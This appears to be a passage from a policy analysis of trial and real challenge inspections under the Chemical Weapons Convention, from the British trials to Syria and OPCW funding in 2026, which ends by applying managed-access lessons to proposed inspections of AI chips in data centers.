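A host may also have an innocent reason to resist access everywhere. If it opens most buildings at once and argues over only three, inspectors can tell which three contain its secrets. But inspectors cannot distinguish resistance meant to protect those secrets from stalling, and by the time they reach the three sensitive buildings they no longer believe what the hosts tell them. Cooper thought this loss of trust outweighed the benefit of concealing which buildings were sensitive. He wanted hosts to base their plans on demonstrating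 compliance, and to stop hiding as much as possible "irrespective of sensitivity".

The hosts must know exactly what they cannot show if they are to give way quickly on everything else. Cooper therefore advises settling minimum secrets and fallback offers in advance. Without such a plan, an escort at a door will probably refuse a request because refusing seems safer than making a mistake. If a senior official overrules the escort an hour later, the inspectors learn that refusals are negotiable and will contest the next one too. A plan also helps prevent a tired negotiator from giving away something important late at night.

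Cooper's advice contains a tension, however, because a restrictive first offer followed by too many small concessions would bring back the haggling that had frustrated the early teams. The British bargained less often by using random selective access, with which one offer could cover a whole building.

Cooper found that relations between inspectors and hosts were likely to be most strained during the reception and briefing, and just afterwards. Relations improved as hosts readily granted reasonable requests, and inspectors who trusted their hosts were more careful with secrets unrelated to the inspection. Hosts would therefore prefer to receive the most difficult requests late in the inspection, but inspectors who need samples have to ask for them early.

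### John Walker's advice to hosts and inspectors

Walker told Tucker's workshop in 2002 that the main lesson of the British trials was that hosts can offer some form of access to any building, provided the access is limited and the hosts prepare the site carefully.

Britain's experience at a nuclear weapons plant supports his claim. But "some form of access" could mean anything from a thorough search to a brief look from the doorway, which would tell inspectors little about a laboratory that might fit in a cupboard. Whether the British experience applies elsewhere also depends on how much risk a government will accept. British officials accepted foreign inspectors in principle at their most secret sites, whereas the US Navy forbids its commanders to admit them to a ship's nuclear propulsion spaces.

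Walker also qualified Cooper's advice to be helpful. In some trials the hosts seemed too eager to assist, and the inspectors became suspicious because they felt they were being led. Excessive help, like obstruction, can make the host appear to be deciding what the team will see. This may be one reason letting the inspectors pick the rooms worked well.

His other advice to hosts was more routine:

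- Do not guess. If nobody present knows the answer to a question, find it out and come back.
- Where there is nothing secret, be as open as possible, because this earns credibility with the team.
- Meet the inspectors twice a day to deal with problems.
- Stay flexible, and don't argue from doctrine.

An escort who guesses at an answer can do more harm than one who gives none. If an escort says that a pipe carries water but the plant's drawings show that it carries solvent, the inspectors cannot tell whether the escort was mistaken or lying, and they will have to spend time investigating the pipe.

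Walker told inspectors to rank their targets at the start, since they would have only 84 hours. He advised them to look for evidence that confirms or contradicts what the hosts say, follow audit trails, and ask for an explanation of anything that does not fit. He also told them to think constantly about how a cheat might be deceiving them, because important clues are easy to miss, and warned against letting the use of equipment dominate the inspection.

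### Ammunition depots in West Germany and France

A West German trial shows that a team might learn a lot with very little equipment. In August 1989 five inspectors visited an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares, with some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes the team as two chemical weapons specialists, two safety experts and an expert on how depots work. An officer played the observer from the requesting state.

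The depot had a few days' notice, roughly what the finished treaty allows at an undeclared site. After the commander's briefing, the inspectors asked questions quickly, partly to see whether the staff would hesitate. The escorts refused to discuss guards and staff numbers, which they considered irrelevant. The team had every gate except the main one closed, then toured the depot by bus and marked buildings on a plan. They looked at the staff's clothing, the treatment of liquid waste and any stunted vegetation.

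The inspectors then walked through the administrative area, making random checks of the medical station, workshops, stores and scrapyard. Before looking at any ammunition, they had formed what they called in their report an "unexpectedly clear assessment" of whether the depot stored or made chemical weapons. A depot that handles nerve agent would normally need decontamination equipment, rescue facilities and staff who take unusual care of their own safety. The inspectors therefore recommended that every inspection include the offices and workshops, even if the suspicion concerns only the bunkers.

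In the ammunition area, the team split into two groups and examined the repair unit, the goods unit and two of the ammunition stores. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, which the team could not have examined without breaking the seals. The team's experts explained how they could use X-rays to look inside a munition, or a stethoscope to detect liquid. After about six hours, the team stopped because it expected to learn nothing more.

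West Germany concluded that such an inspection could dispel the suspicion "with sufficient certainty" and without exposing secrets. This was too confident, because the inspectors opened only two stores and did not test how long it would take to use the mobile equipment and analyze samples, which their own report recommended testing in further trials. Indirect signs of this kind work best when a government looks after its chemical weapons properly, and would be much less reliable if it had put a few hundred shells in an ordinary bunker without telling anyone at the medical station.

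The trial exposed some practical problems. Closing and watching all the gates of a large depot would take many people, so the Germans thought the inspection team should bring support staff. They also wanted the treaty to define precisely what the observer could see and ask. The treaty instead lets the inspected state decide what access the observer gets.

France held its first exploratory trial on 6 and 7 June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive". According to the news chronology published with Cooper's article, France reported on the trial in August, in CD/1029, and concluded that more trials were necessary. A depot with few secrets is a sensible place to rehearse the logistics of an inspection, but it does little to test managed access.

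### Joint trials and the American–Soviet plan

Britain and Germany also held two joint practice inspections. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents, dates their 26-page report, CD/1056, to 8 February 1991. Unlike national trials, joint trials can test whether hosts will open a sensitive room to another government's inspectors. The test is fairly easy for two NATO allies, since they already share many military secrets.

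Trials between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been much more demanding. In August 1990 their negotiators reached preliminary agreement in Geneva on two bilateral trial challenge inspections, according to the chronology that records the French trial. A year later critics still complained that the United States had not tried managed access at its secret sites, so the plan had evidently not yet led to a trial at any of them.

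If the United States and the Soviet Union had gone ahead with trial inspections at sensitive sites, American officials could have tested their concerns about stealth aircraft with real Soviet inspectors. They would also have learned whether a host country could satisfy inspectors who had suspected it of cheating for decades.

### Trials at chemical plants

After the program at government sites, British officials carried out a full practice challenge inspection at a large, complex civil chemical plant, then visited a smaller one. Their June 1991 report, CD/1080, is among the papers that the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published.

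The inspectors wanted to take samples to confirm that the large plant was making what its managers said and contained no controlled chemicals. The company objected to detailed analysis at two of the places the inspectors chose because it feared that the results would identify the ingredients of its reactions, which could let a competitor work out how the reactions proceeded. The two sides agreed that the company would analyze the samples in its own laboratory while the inspectors supervised closely.

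Having the company analyze samples on its own equipment kept the data in its hands, but made it easier for a dishonest company to cheat by swapping a sample or adjusting an instrument to miss a particular compound. The inspectors would have to understand the equipment well and watch every step. Tucker recommended that inspectors do the analysis themselves in front of the hosts, which avoids this problem but lets the inspectors see more.

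The British report also suggested tests for single elements. Many classic chemical weapons contain phosphorus or sulphur, and an instrument that detects only these elements does not reveal the rest of a company's recipe. If a sample contains no phosphorus, the inspectors can rule out sarin. A positive result is harder to interpret, because many pesticides also contain phosphorus. The test would not find chlorine, and British officials accepted that it might not work in every case.

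Several of their findings concerned ordinary obstacles to sampling:

- The job needs at least three people and takes a lot of time.
- Diagrams of how materials flow through the plant reduce the number of samples, because inspectors can see where to take them.
- Gravity meters could help to find underground tanks and pipes.
- Inspectors who lack recognized safety training may have to complete it on site, and their equipment may need separate approval.

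Safety requirements give an uncooperative host a good excuse for delay, because they are hard to object to. The officials recommended international standards so that inspectors would arrive qualified. Britain returned to the subject in August 1992 with a 17-page paper on safety rules for inspections, which CBW Events also lists.

Apart from its employees' time, the inspection cost the company relatively little directly. Its main financial worry was that an inspection might interrupt production or delay deliveries. The officials therefore proposed letting traffic through the gates, with random checks. They also thought a senior policy or military official should lead the host team and deal with the inspectors, so that the plant manager would not have to.

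The officials concluded that a breach might be harder to find at a chemical site than at a military one, but that a cheat would still face "a significant risk of discovery" if inspectors looked widely at equipment and records. The comparison with military sites is convincing, because a chemical plant has innocent reasons to own reactors, toxic ingredients and protective suits. The claim about the risk of discovery rests on the officials' judgment after visiting two plants.

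### Challenge trials and routine trials

Governments were also rehearsing routine inspections in the same years, usually calling them "national trial inspections". These trials tested whether inspectors could account for the chemicals at a declared plant and did not involve investigating an accusation. In Canada's second trial, at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec, the inspectors mainly tracked the use of a substance that stood in for a Schedule 2 chemical. Such trials produced evidence about commercial secrets and bookkeeping, but none about how to satisfy suspicious inspectors at a missile store.

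The list of papers from the Conference on Disarmament (1990) contains ten reports on trial challenge inspections for that year's session, from Britain, France, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union and the two German states. The Soviet trial took place at a military facility. The German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) covers one East German trial, and its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), which the UN library indexes under military bases, covers another.

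All seven states belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact. India and Yugoslavia, which feared that rivals would abuse challenge inspections, reported that year only on national trial inspections. China submitted its position on challenge inspections without a trial. The governments with the strongest doubts about the procedure had therefore published no experience of it.

### Friendly inspectors and innocent hosts

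In a national trial, the inspectors and the hosts come from the same country. If a British nuclear scientist works out the purpose of a British weapons building, no secret reaches a foreign power, so the hosts risk little by allowing generous access. The trials are therefore weaker evidence of how much access a government would give foreign inspectors to such a building.

The findings about suspicion are more robust. British inspectors had little reason to believe their own air force was hiding nerve gas, but they still became frustrated and distrustful when their hosts obstructed them. A foreign team investigating a real accusation would probably be no more patient.

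None of the published accounts of these challenge trials mentions a violation that the hosts had hidden for the inspectors to find. As far as anyone has reported, every host was innocent, so a team that always ended up satisfied would have been right every time, however poor its methods. The trials could show that an innocent state can satisfy inspectors without revealing everything, but not how often a guilty state would also satisfy them.

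Norwegian scientists showed how to build such a test in a related field, the investigation of alleged chemical attacks. In another paper from the Conference on Disarmament's 1991 volume, they reported adding real chemical warfare agents to samples of soil, sand, water and protective clothing. They left the samples out in the weather at an air base and then treated them like samples from a simulated attack. Because they knew what they had added, they could check whether their methods found it.

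An equivalent trial for challenge inspections could have used dummy shells or forged production records. The organizers would have had to leave some sites with nothing hidden, since inspectors who know there is always something to find will keep looking. They would also have needed many sites. Even if Britain had hidden something at all six and the inspectors had found it every time, luck could have played a large part, because a team that detects only 61% of violations has about a one in 20 chance of six successes in a row.

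The published accounts also don't describe any measurement of what the inspectors learned about unrelated secrets. Cooper states that the covers and the limited choice of zones prevented the team from working out what the nuclear components building was for, but he doesn't explain how the hosts knew this. The hosts could have asked the nuclear scientist on the team to write down a best guess about the building's purpose and the amount of material in it, and then compared the guess with the truth. Even a wrong guess would not have shown that the secrets were safe, because a foreign government could combine an inspector's observations with satellite images and other intelligence.

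In a three-day trial at another company's plant, reported as CD/1082, the managers relied on an undertaking, which every inspector had to sign, not to disclose any data from the visit. It covered all the data because the participants did not think they could separate the confidential facts from the rest.

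## Exercises since 1997 and the absence of a real inspection

After the Convention entered into force in 1997, some exercises included outsiders, which most earlier trials had not. In June 1999 Britain rehearsed a challenge inspection at one of its defence facilities with inspectors and observers from the OPCW and other countries, according to Hansard (1999). Their presence made this a harder test for the hosts than an all-British trial. The minister, Doug Henderson, called the exercise the latest in a successful series but did not tell Parliament what the visitors had asked to see or what the hosts had withheld.

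Tucker reports that by 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial challenge inspections. India, which had long worried about abuse, had reported no such trials in 1990. A government can learn from a trial at home how to defend a site, but the trial doesn't necessarily make it more willing to accuse another government.

Greengarden mentions later exercises in the United States in 2001 and at a military base in Charleston in 2019, and one that the OPCW filmed in 2011. A speaker in the film said that inspectors would most probably face an uncooperative host.

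Each trial held up to 2002 used a team of only about ten inspectors. A large military base or chemical complex could require many more.

### The Washington workshop of 2002

In May 2002, 28 experts from the United States, Canada, South Africa and five European countries met in Washington and discussed a challenge inspection by a team of 30 at a fictional 700-acre complex in Erehwon. They worked through the case on paper, so they could identify problems but could not measure how long each step would take.

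Even 30 inspectors are few for Erehwon's complex. If each works eight hours in every 24, about ten are on duty at any time. The complex has two road gates that need watching day and night, and the team also posts inspectors on a bridge that overlooks the fence. With two people at each of these three posts, only four are left to search 50 buildings. A team of ten would have only three people on duty at a time, too few to staff the posts.

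Getting inspectors to the country is another problem because the OPCW has no aircraft. Negotiators once considered buying some, and the Secretariat looked into chartering planes from the UN World Food Programme, but both options cost too much. Charter flights also need visas for the crew and permission from countries along the route. The Secretariat concluded that commercial airlines were the quickest and cheapest option, which is why Erehwon's inspectors arrive on four flights.

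The inspectors' equipment weighs six tons. An uncooperative host can spend four to six hours checking every item at the airport, and the inspectors need another four to six hours to unpack and calibrate their laboratory. The experts recommended sending an advance party with enough people to watch every entrance and one extra person.

Inspectors can miss evidence when they don't speak the local language. At a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. With gaps like that, an inspector may not notice when two employees contradict each other. The Secretariat cannot quickly add outside interpreters to a team, because member states must first have the chance to object to them. The experts suggested that contractors could translate faxed documents and recordings remotely. In 2002 the OPCW did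 not recruit specialists in computer forensics, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed.

The experts were skeptical of the protections that managed access gives the host. Tucker writes that it offers "few if any benefits to the inspection team" and that inspectors naturally become suspicious when a host restricts too much. This is true once the team is on site, but governments with secret sites might never have accepted inspections they could not refuse if they could not have protected anything there, so inspectors owe part of their access to the same rules.

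The experts had seen chemical companies give some of the best opening briefings during routine inspections. Some of the worst came from American military sites during challenge inspection exercises, where officials tended to reveal as little as possible. British officials, by contrast, had learned to recommend early openness.

The experts thought an inspection could fail in two ways. The Director-General might write a mandate so vague that even a cooperative host could not settle the matter, or the two sides might never agree on how much access was needed to address the suspicion.

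In the scenario, the OPCW announces only that an inspection is under way in an unnamed country. The country's name leaks, television crews gather at the main gate, and reporters hire boats to watch the site from the river. Erehwon's officials hold daily briefings, where they call the inspection frivolous and harmful to the economy, while the State Department briefs reporters in Washington. The inspectors say almost nothing, although they know the most about what is happening.

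The experts expected the inspected state to largely control the press coverage, and thought that if the team leader stayed silent, the state could turn reporters against the inspection. They wanted the team to include a senior press adviser, and they wanted individual inspectors to stay away from reporters. They also advised senior OPCW officials not to take rigid public positions while the team still needed room to bargain.

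The observer can also become a source of bad publicity. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect and pursued it energetically. The hosts confined him to a small room for the rest of the inspection. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Confining him may have protected some secrets, but it also gave him a story that reporters could understand more easily than a dispute over laboratory samples.

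### Readiness in 2025 and the money missing in 2026

The OPCW's readiness note of July 2025 describes a good deal of training. Eleven new inspectors completed their initial courses in the preceding year. Sixteen people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and 18 inspectors took a course in negotiation. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced complex scenarios with real chemical agents in Slovakia. Each listed course and exercise involved fewer than 30 people, so none could have tested the large-team problems that worried the experts in 2002.

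Inspectors may normally serve at most seven years. No one has carried out a real challenge inspection, so inspectors can learn about them only from training and exercises, and much of that knowledge is lost when they leave. In November 2024 the member states allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, which the Secretariat says has helped noticeably.

Many governments have not completed their own preparations for a challenge inspection. Besides the missing visas and points of entry, the Secretariat had no record on radio frequencies for 107 of the 193 member states by 31 May 2025. Inspectors need radios to coordinate when they are split between gates and buildings. Only 51 states had given permanent clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft. Another 15 renewed theirs each year, and 28 had explained how to get one quickly. A host could settle all this in a few hours if it were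 willing, or use any of these gaps as an excuse for delay.

Funding is also uncertain. In 2002 the OPCW's budget had no separate item for challenge inspections, so the inspection of Erehwon would have forced it to cut routine ones. The workshop suggested a contingency fund, but held that cost should not decide whether a state requested an inspection. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. According to Deutsch, Director-General Dallafior told her staff in November 2026 that operational activities would pause in December. The OPCW would still be legally required to act on a request made that month, despite missing a quarter of its budget.

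However, a shortage of money cannot explain the absence of challenge inspections for the whole period since 1997. The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in its first two decades, by Greengarden's count. It had inspectors and could send them abroad, but no government requested a challenge inspection. No public report of a request has appeared since the July 2025 note either.

### Iran and the price of naming a site

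In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons and of holding several thousand metric tons of agent. Iran denied breaking the Convention. The United States never requested an inspection, and Greengarden cites Tucker's suggestion that officials may have been reluctant to reveal their intelligence.

A request for a challenge inspection can expose a state's sources even if the state leaves them out of it, because the request must lead to a particular site, whereas a public accusation need only name a country. Once Iranian officials knew which building the Americans suspected, they could ask who had known about it and what a satellite might have seen there. The Washington experts also expected anything discussed in the Executive Council to leak, because delegates report to their governments.

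Secrecy also weakens the inspection, because inspectors need fairly precise information to search a large site. The requesting state can let its observer pass on the details in confidence, or rely on press reports and other public material. If all its evidence comes from one informant, neither option protects that person much.

At about 20 tons per bunker, the rough average for the Blue Grass depot, even 2,000 tons of agent in munitions would fill about 100 bunkers. Iran could hardly have emptied them in the two days before inspectors reached the gates. If American officials believed their estimate and knew where the stock was, they had good reason to expect an inspection to find something. Protecting sources is a plausible reason for not requesting one, but officials may instead have not known the location, had less confidence in the estimate than the accusation implied, or decided that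 a request would do too much political harm.

Requesting a challenge inspection is politically difficult partly because states disagree over procedure. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests one. The European Union replied that the negotiators had replaced "shall make every effort" with "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". The European reading is stronger because the same paragraph of the Convention preserves the right to request an inspection. Yet the Washington experts thought that many governments would regard a request without private consultation as a "slap in the face". A state that skips consultation to avoid giving a violator time to clear the site may therefore lose the support it needs in the Council afterwards.

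### Syria and the use of other missions

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, but its forces kept using such weapons. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack on Douma, a rebel-held town, killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites, including the Barzah research center. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they knew the locations well enough to target them and so could have drawn a perimeter for inspectors. The strikes also revealed to Syria which sites the allies suspected, so the need for secrecy cannot explain why they chose missiles over an inspection.

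Fear of retaliation might explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection. Many observers of the Geneva talks had trusted the threat of a return inspection to discourage abuse, but it can also discourage an honest request. The United States had adversaries that might have responded to a US request with one of their own. Cuba had accused it of violating the Convention at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, though Cuba never requested an inspection there.

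Greengarden proposes that several states request the inspection jointly, so that no single one becomes the target of retaliation. He expects the Council to vote down a baseless counter-request from Syria. That seems optimistic, because blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and any 11 members could prevent that by abstaining. He relies on the same rule when he argues that the Council would not block an American request. A coalition would also give Syria more countries in which to request an inspection. Managed access does reduce the danger, because it would let the United States protect its secrets during a retaliatory inspection, as Syria could during the first.

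A more serious risk was that a challenge inspection would produce a clean report. The inspectors visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported no violations, but Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first visit. It learned of the plan on 19 January, postponed the visit on security grounds and admitted the team on 25 February. A challenge inspection would have cut the notice to about five days, with inspectors at the gates for the last three. But the inspectors would have had weaker rights inside the buildings, because Syria could have negotiated over each room instead of having to give them unfettered access.

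Laura Holgate, a former official in the Obama administration, warned that an OPCW team that went to Syria and found nothing would give Russia ammunition against the organisation. The easier it is for a guilty state to obtain a clean report, the less such a report should change a government's mind. Suppose a guilty state has an even chance of passing and an innocent state always passes. A government that was 80% sure of Syria's guilt should still be 67% sure after a clean report, while one that was 50% sure should drop to 33%. The accuser would still believe Syria was guilty but would lose the undecided governments whose votes it needed.

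The accuser could request another inspection, since the Convention does not limit the number of requests. But Syria could more easily call the second request an abuse if the first inspection had found nothing.

Governments also had less confrontational options than challenge inspections. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate alleged attacks in Syria, and the mission later concluded that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon at Douma. The OPCW lists other special operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. When a state asks for help after a poisoning on its own soil, the experts can collect evidence without demanding access to another country.

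States have also jointly demanded answers from Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, as Quinn (2021) describes in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government called on Sudan to release the findings of its own investigation into alleged chemical attacks.

These methods work best after an attack, when there are victims and a site to sample, and are poor at finding hidden stocks. After rebels overthrew Syrian President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, experts from his chemical weapons program revealed a location with undeclared items, and an OPCW team visited it in early 2026, according to the OPCW. In July the Executive Council approved plans to destroy part of a newly declared stockpile, including materials for making a nerve agent (AP, 2026). By September the Syrian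 authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

After more than a decade of other missions, there were still weapons for a new government to declare. A challenge inspection might have found some of them earlier, but only if the requesting state had known where to look. American officials believed in 2018 that the remaining chemicals were scattered, some of them in schools and apartment buildings. Inspectors learned of the undeclared location after the government had fallen, from people who had worked for the program.

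### Whether managed access discourages requests

Managed access could be one reason no state has requested a challenge inspection. A violator can keep inspectors out of the room that matters, so the requesting state should expect an ambiguous report at best. It would face the full diplomatic consequences of making an accusation, with only a modest chance of proof. If inspectors could open every door, that chance would be higher and states would have more reason to request an inspection.

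According to the OPCW, no state has ever requested an investigation of alleged use under the Convention's formal procedure either. That procedure allows inspectors to take whatever samples they consider necessary. The comparison with challenge inspections is imperfect, because special missions have taken over much of the work of investigating alleged use. Still, strong rights for inspectors have not been enough to make governments use the procedure.

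Several of the other deterrents apply before an inspection begins. A requesting state has to name a site, offend another government and accept that it may be inspected in return. Full access would make a return inspection more worrying. American officials who worried in 1991 about stealth aircraft would have had more reason to avoid provoking a counter-request if they had been unable to cover anything. Managed access probably discourages requests by making proof less likely, but removing it would discourage them too.

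In a book reviewed for NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat criticize the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency for not going further with tools such as challenge inspections. The reviewer replies that member states may not want them to go that far. The reviewer is right about challenge inspections, because the Secretariat cannot request one.

Disuse also makes the first request harder. The Washington experts thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, and some wanted governments to require less evidence before making a request. By 2002 the procedure had gone unused for five years, and the experts no longer considered it a normal part of verification. People had come to expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation. A government could lower the stakes by starting with a minor matter, but the experts feared that a trivial or unfounded request would do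 as much damage as making no request. They agreed that the first inspection was long overdue, but they did not find an easy occasion for it.

### What an unused procedure can deter

A violator can't be sure that next year will pass without a challenge inspection just because previous years have. If requests for challenge inspections came at random at an average rate of one every nine years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none between April 1997 and July 2025. The record is therefore barely consistent with that rate, which a cautious government would consider a serious risk.

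For a government planning a secret program, Syria is better evidence than the number of years without a challenge inspection. There were attacks, victims and sites that foreign governments had publicly identified, yet no state requested a challenge inspection. A state that keeps its weapons hidden and never uses them would reasonably expect to attract less attention. Syria did lose its voting rights at the OPCW, but for using chemical weapons, not because inspectors had found a hidden factory. It regained them only in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

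The possibility of an inspection may affect how a government runs a secret chemical weapons program more than whether it has one. A careful violator would avoid keeping a thousand tons in one depot, which inspectors might reach within days. It would use a small laboratory on a military base, or spread its stock among several sites and prepare a cover story for each. These precautions make the program less useful in a war and mean more people know about it, any of whom may later talk. Nobody can measure how often such difficulties have persuaded a government to give up, since it would have no reason to reveal that it had considered cheating.

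The effect also depends on whether inspectors could actually come. The OPCW's readiness notes are public, so a government can see how many states have yet to supply visas, entry points and radio frequencies. In December 2026, it can also see that the OPCW has paused to work out what it can afford.

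## Counting and checking chips in AI data centers

A data center is a building full of computers, which stand in tall cabinets called racks. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI development by tracking those chips. Inspectors under these treaties would have to check sensitive sites without learning too much about them, the same problem that led the chemical weapons negotiators to managed access. As of December 2026, governments had not announced any agreement to inspect one another's AI data centers.

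The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a building that its government had declared.

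### What inspectors would look for

Smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a cluster could reach their training limit and the methods they consider most useful to other countries for finding the cluster.

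| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the training limit | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, informants, perhaps satellites |
| 100 | 4 months | Sales records, informants, tracking of smugglers |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, informants, tracking of smugglers |

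A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit within two weeks without being detected by satellites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so smaller and smaller clusters would matter over time.

Sales records leave large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It linked just 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. A government might also hide chips in an unusual place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers heat, sound and images as ways to find clusters on the seabed, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they are.

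Once inspectors are inside a building, a large cluster is hard to mistake for anything else. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter, because a smelter's huge power supply could disguise a data center. Managed access would suit these visits well, because the smelter's owner could cover the process controls and still let inspectors walk through the halls to confirm that there are no rows of racks.

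At declared sites, inspectors would compare the chips with a register. The draft treaty gives each government 120 days to list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days. Broken chips stay on the list until inspectors certify their destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors check a random sample of the registered chips and install cameras to detect later removals.

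*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes such a visit step by step in the context of American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces those controls and also escorts OPCW teams at American companies. Before the visit, the data center's owner supplies a rack map, an inventory with serial numbers, shipping records and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, check that the equipment works and look for signs of replaced labels.

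These precautions respond to a 2026 case in which American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. The plotters allegedly set up dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines they had already shipped. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

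In a chemical inspection of an ammunition depot, inspectors look for items that should not be there. Inspectors counting chips must also notice when chips are missing, since these may have been moved to an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

Inspectors would also check the monitoring equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose devices that record the traffic between chips and sensors that measure their power use. An owner could defeat either by opening a cabinet and rewiring it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. Each seal has its own identifier and shows if someone has broken it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard, so that tampering leaves evidence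 even if no device can be made tamper-proof. That standard works only if somebody regularly checks the devices, so it increases the need for visits.

### Inspections on suspicion

Challenge inspections appear in six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. An earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), also listed them as the way to check "arbitrary locations".

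The draft treaty allows a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The suspected state must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues say they modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centers, whereas an inspected state has no vote under the Convention. The draft treaty also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors.

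Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari take the opposite approach in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful protector. In their plan, an unusual pattern in data such as power use or chip exports could trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would remove one likely reason the chemical procedure has gone unused. But the trigger has to be reliable, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. The system could quickly lose support if innocent factories were inspected frequently.

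*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and "request managed access when evidence suggests noncompliance". Daley does not say what the host could cover from view or what it would have to do in return.

The draft treaty's article on challenge inspections has no managed access procedure either. It only requires inspectors to "take absolute care" to protect sensitive information and to pass on what is relevant. Another article, on declared sites, comes closer to managed access by allowing sensitive facilities, such as those of intelligence agencies, to have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". The treaty's technical body would coordinate these arrangements, whereas under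 Part X the host negotiates them when inspectors arrive.

The draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention when monitoring falls short. If the technical body cannot be sure what the chips at a declared site are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. Under the Convention, a host that closes a room to inspectors can keep using it while governments argue about the report. The draft gives owners a much stronger reason to offer access, because they lose money every hour their chips are off.

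### Which chemical measures would carry over

A perimeter with guarded exits would work well around a large cluster because moving the servers takes many trucks. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If the servers were removed before inspectors arrived, the remaining cooling plant and power lines would not prove that they had contained AI chips, since ordinary data centers also need power and cooling. Chips also leave no residue like that of a nerve agent, so late inspectors would find less evidence than they would at a chemical plant.

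Smaller clusters would be easier to smuggle out. Three eight-chip servers exceed the draft treaty's limit and would fit in a van. Part X exempts people and personal cars from searches on the way out, so staff could remove such a cluster in a few trips. The draft closes this gap by letting officials check any person or vehicle that leaves during the 24 hours before entry. These checks would be a heavy burden at a large site, but the older method of watching for large vehicles would not be enough, because a single chip fits in a rucksack. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors used that method for missiles, which need a truck. The inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

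A cluster can also extend beyond a site's fence. Chips in different buildings can train one model together over fast cables, and the draft treaty counts chips that do so as a single cluster. Inspectors who check only one building may find a lawful number of chips and miss the rest.

Covers are more of a problem because chips are so small. British hosts could argue that a covered object was too small to hold anything relevant, but that argument would rarely work for chips. One NVIDIA rack holds 72 AI chips, so a sheet over one cabinet could hide more than four times the draft treaty's limit. It could also hide that a registered server is missing.

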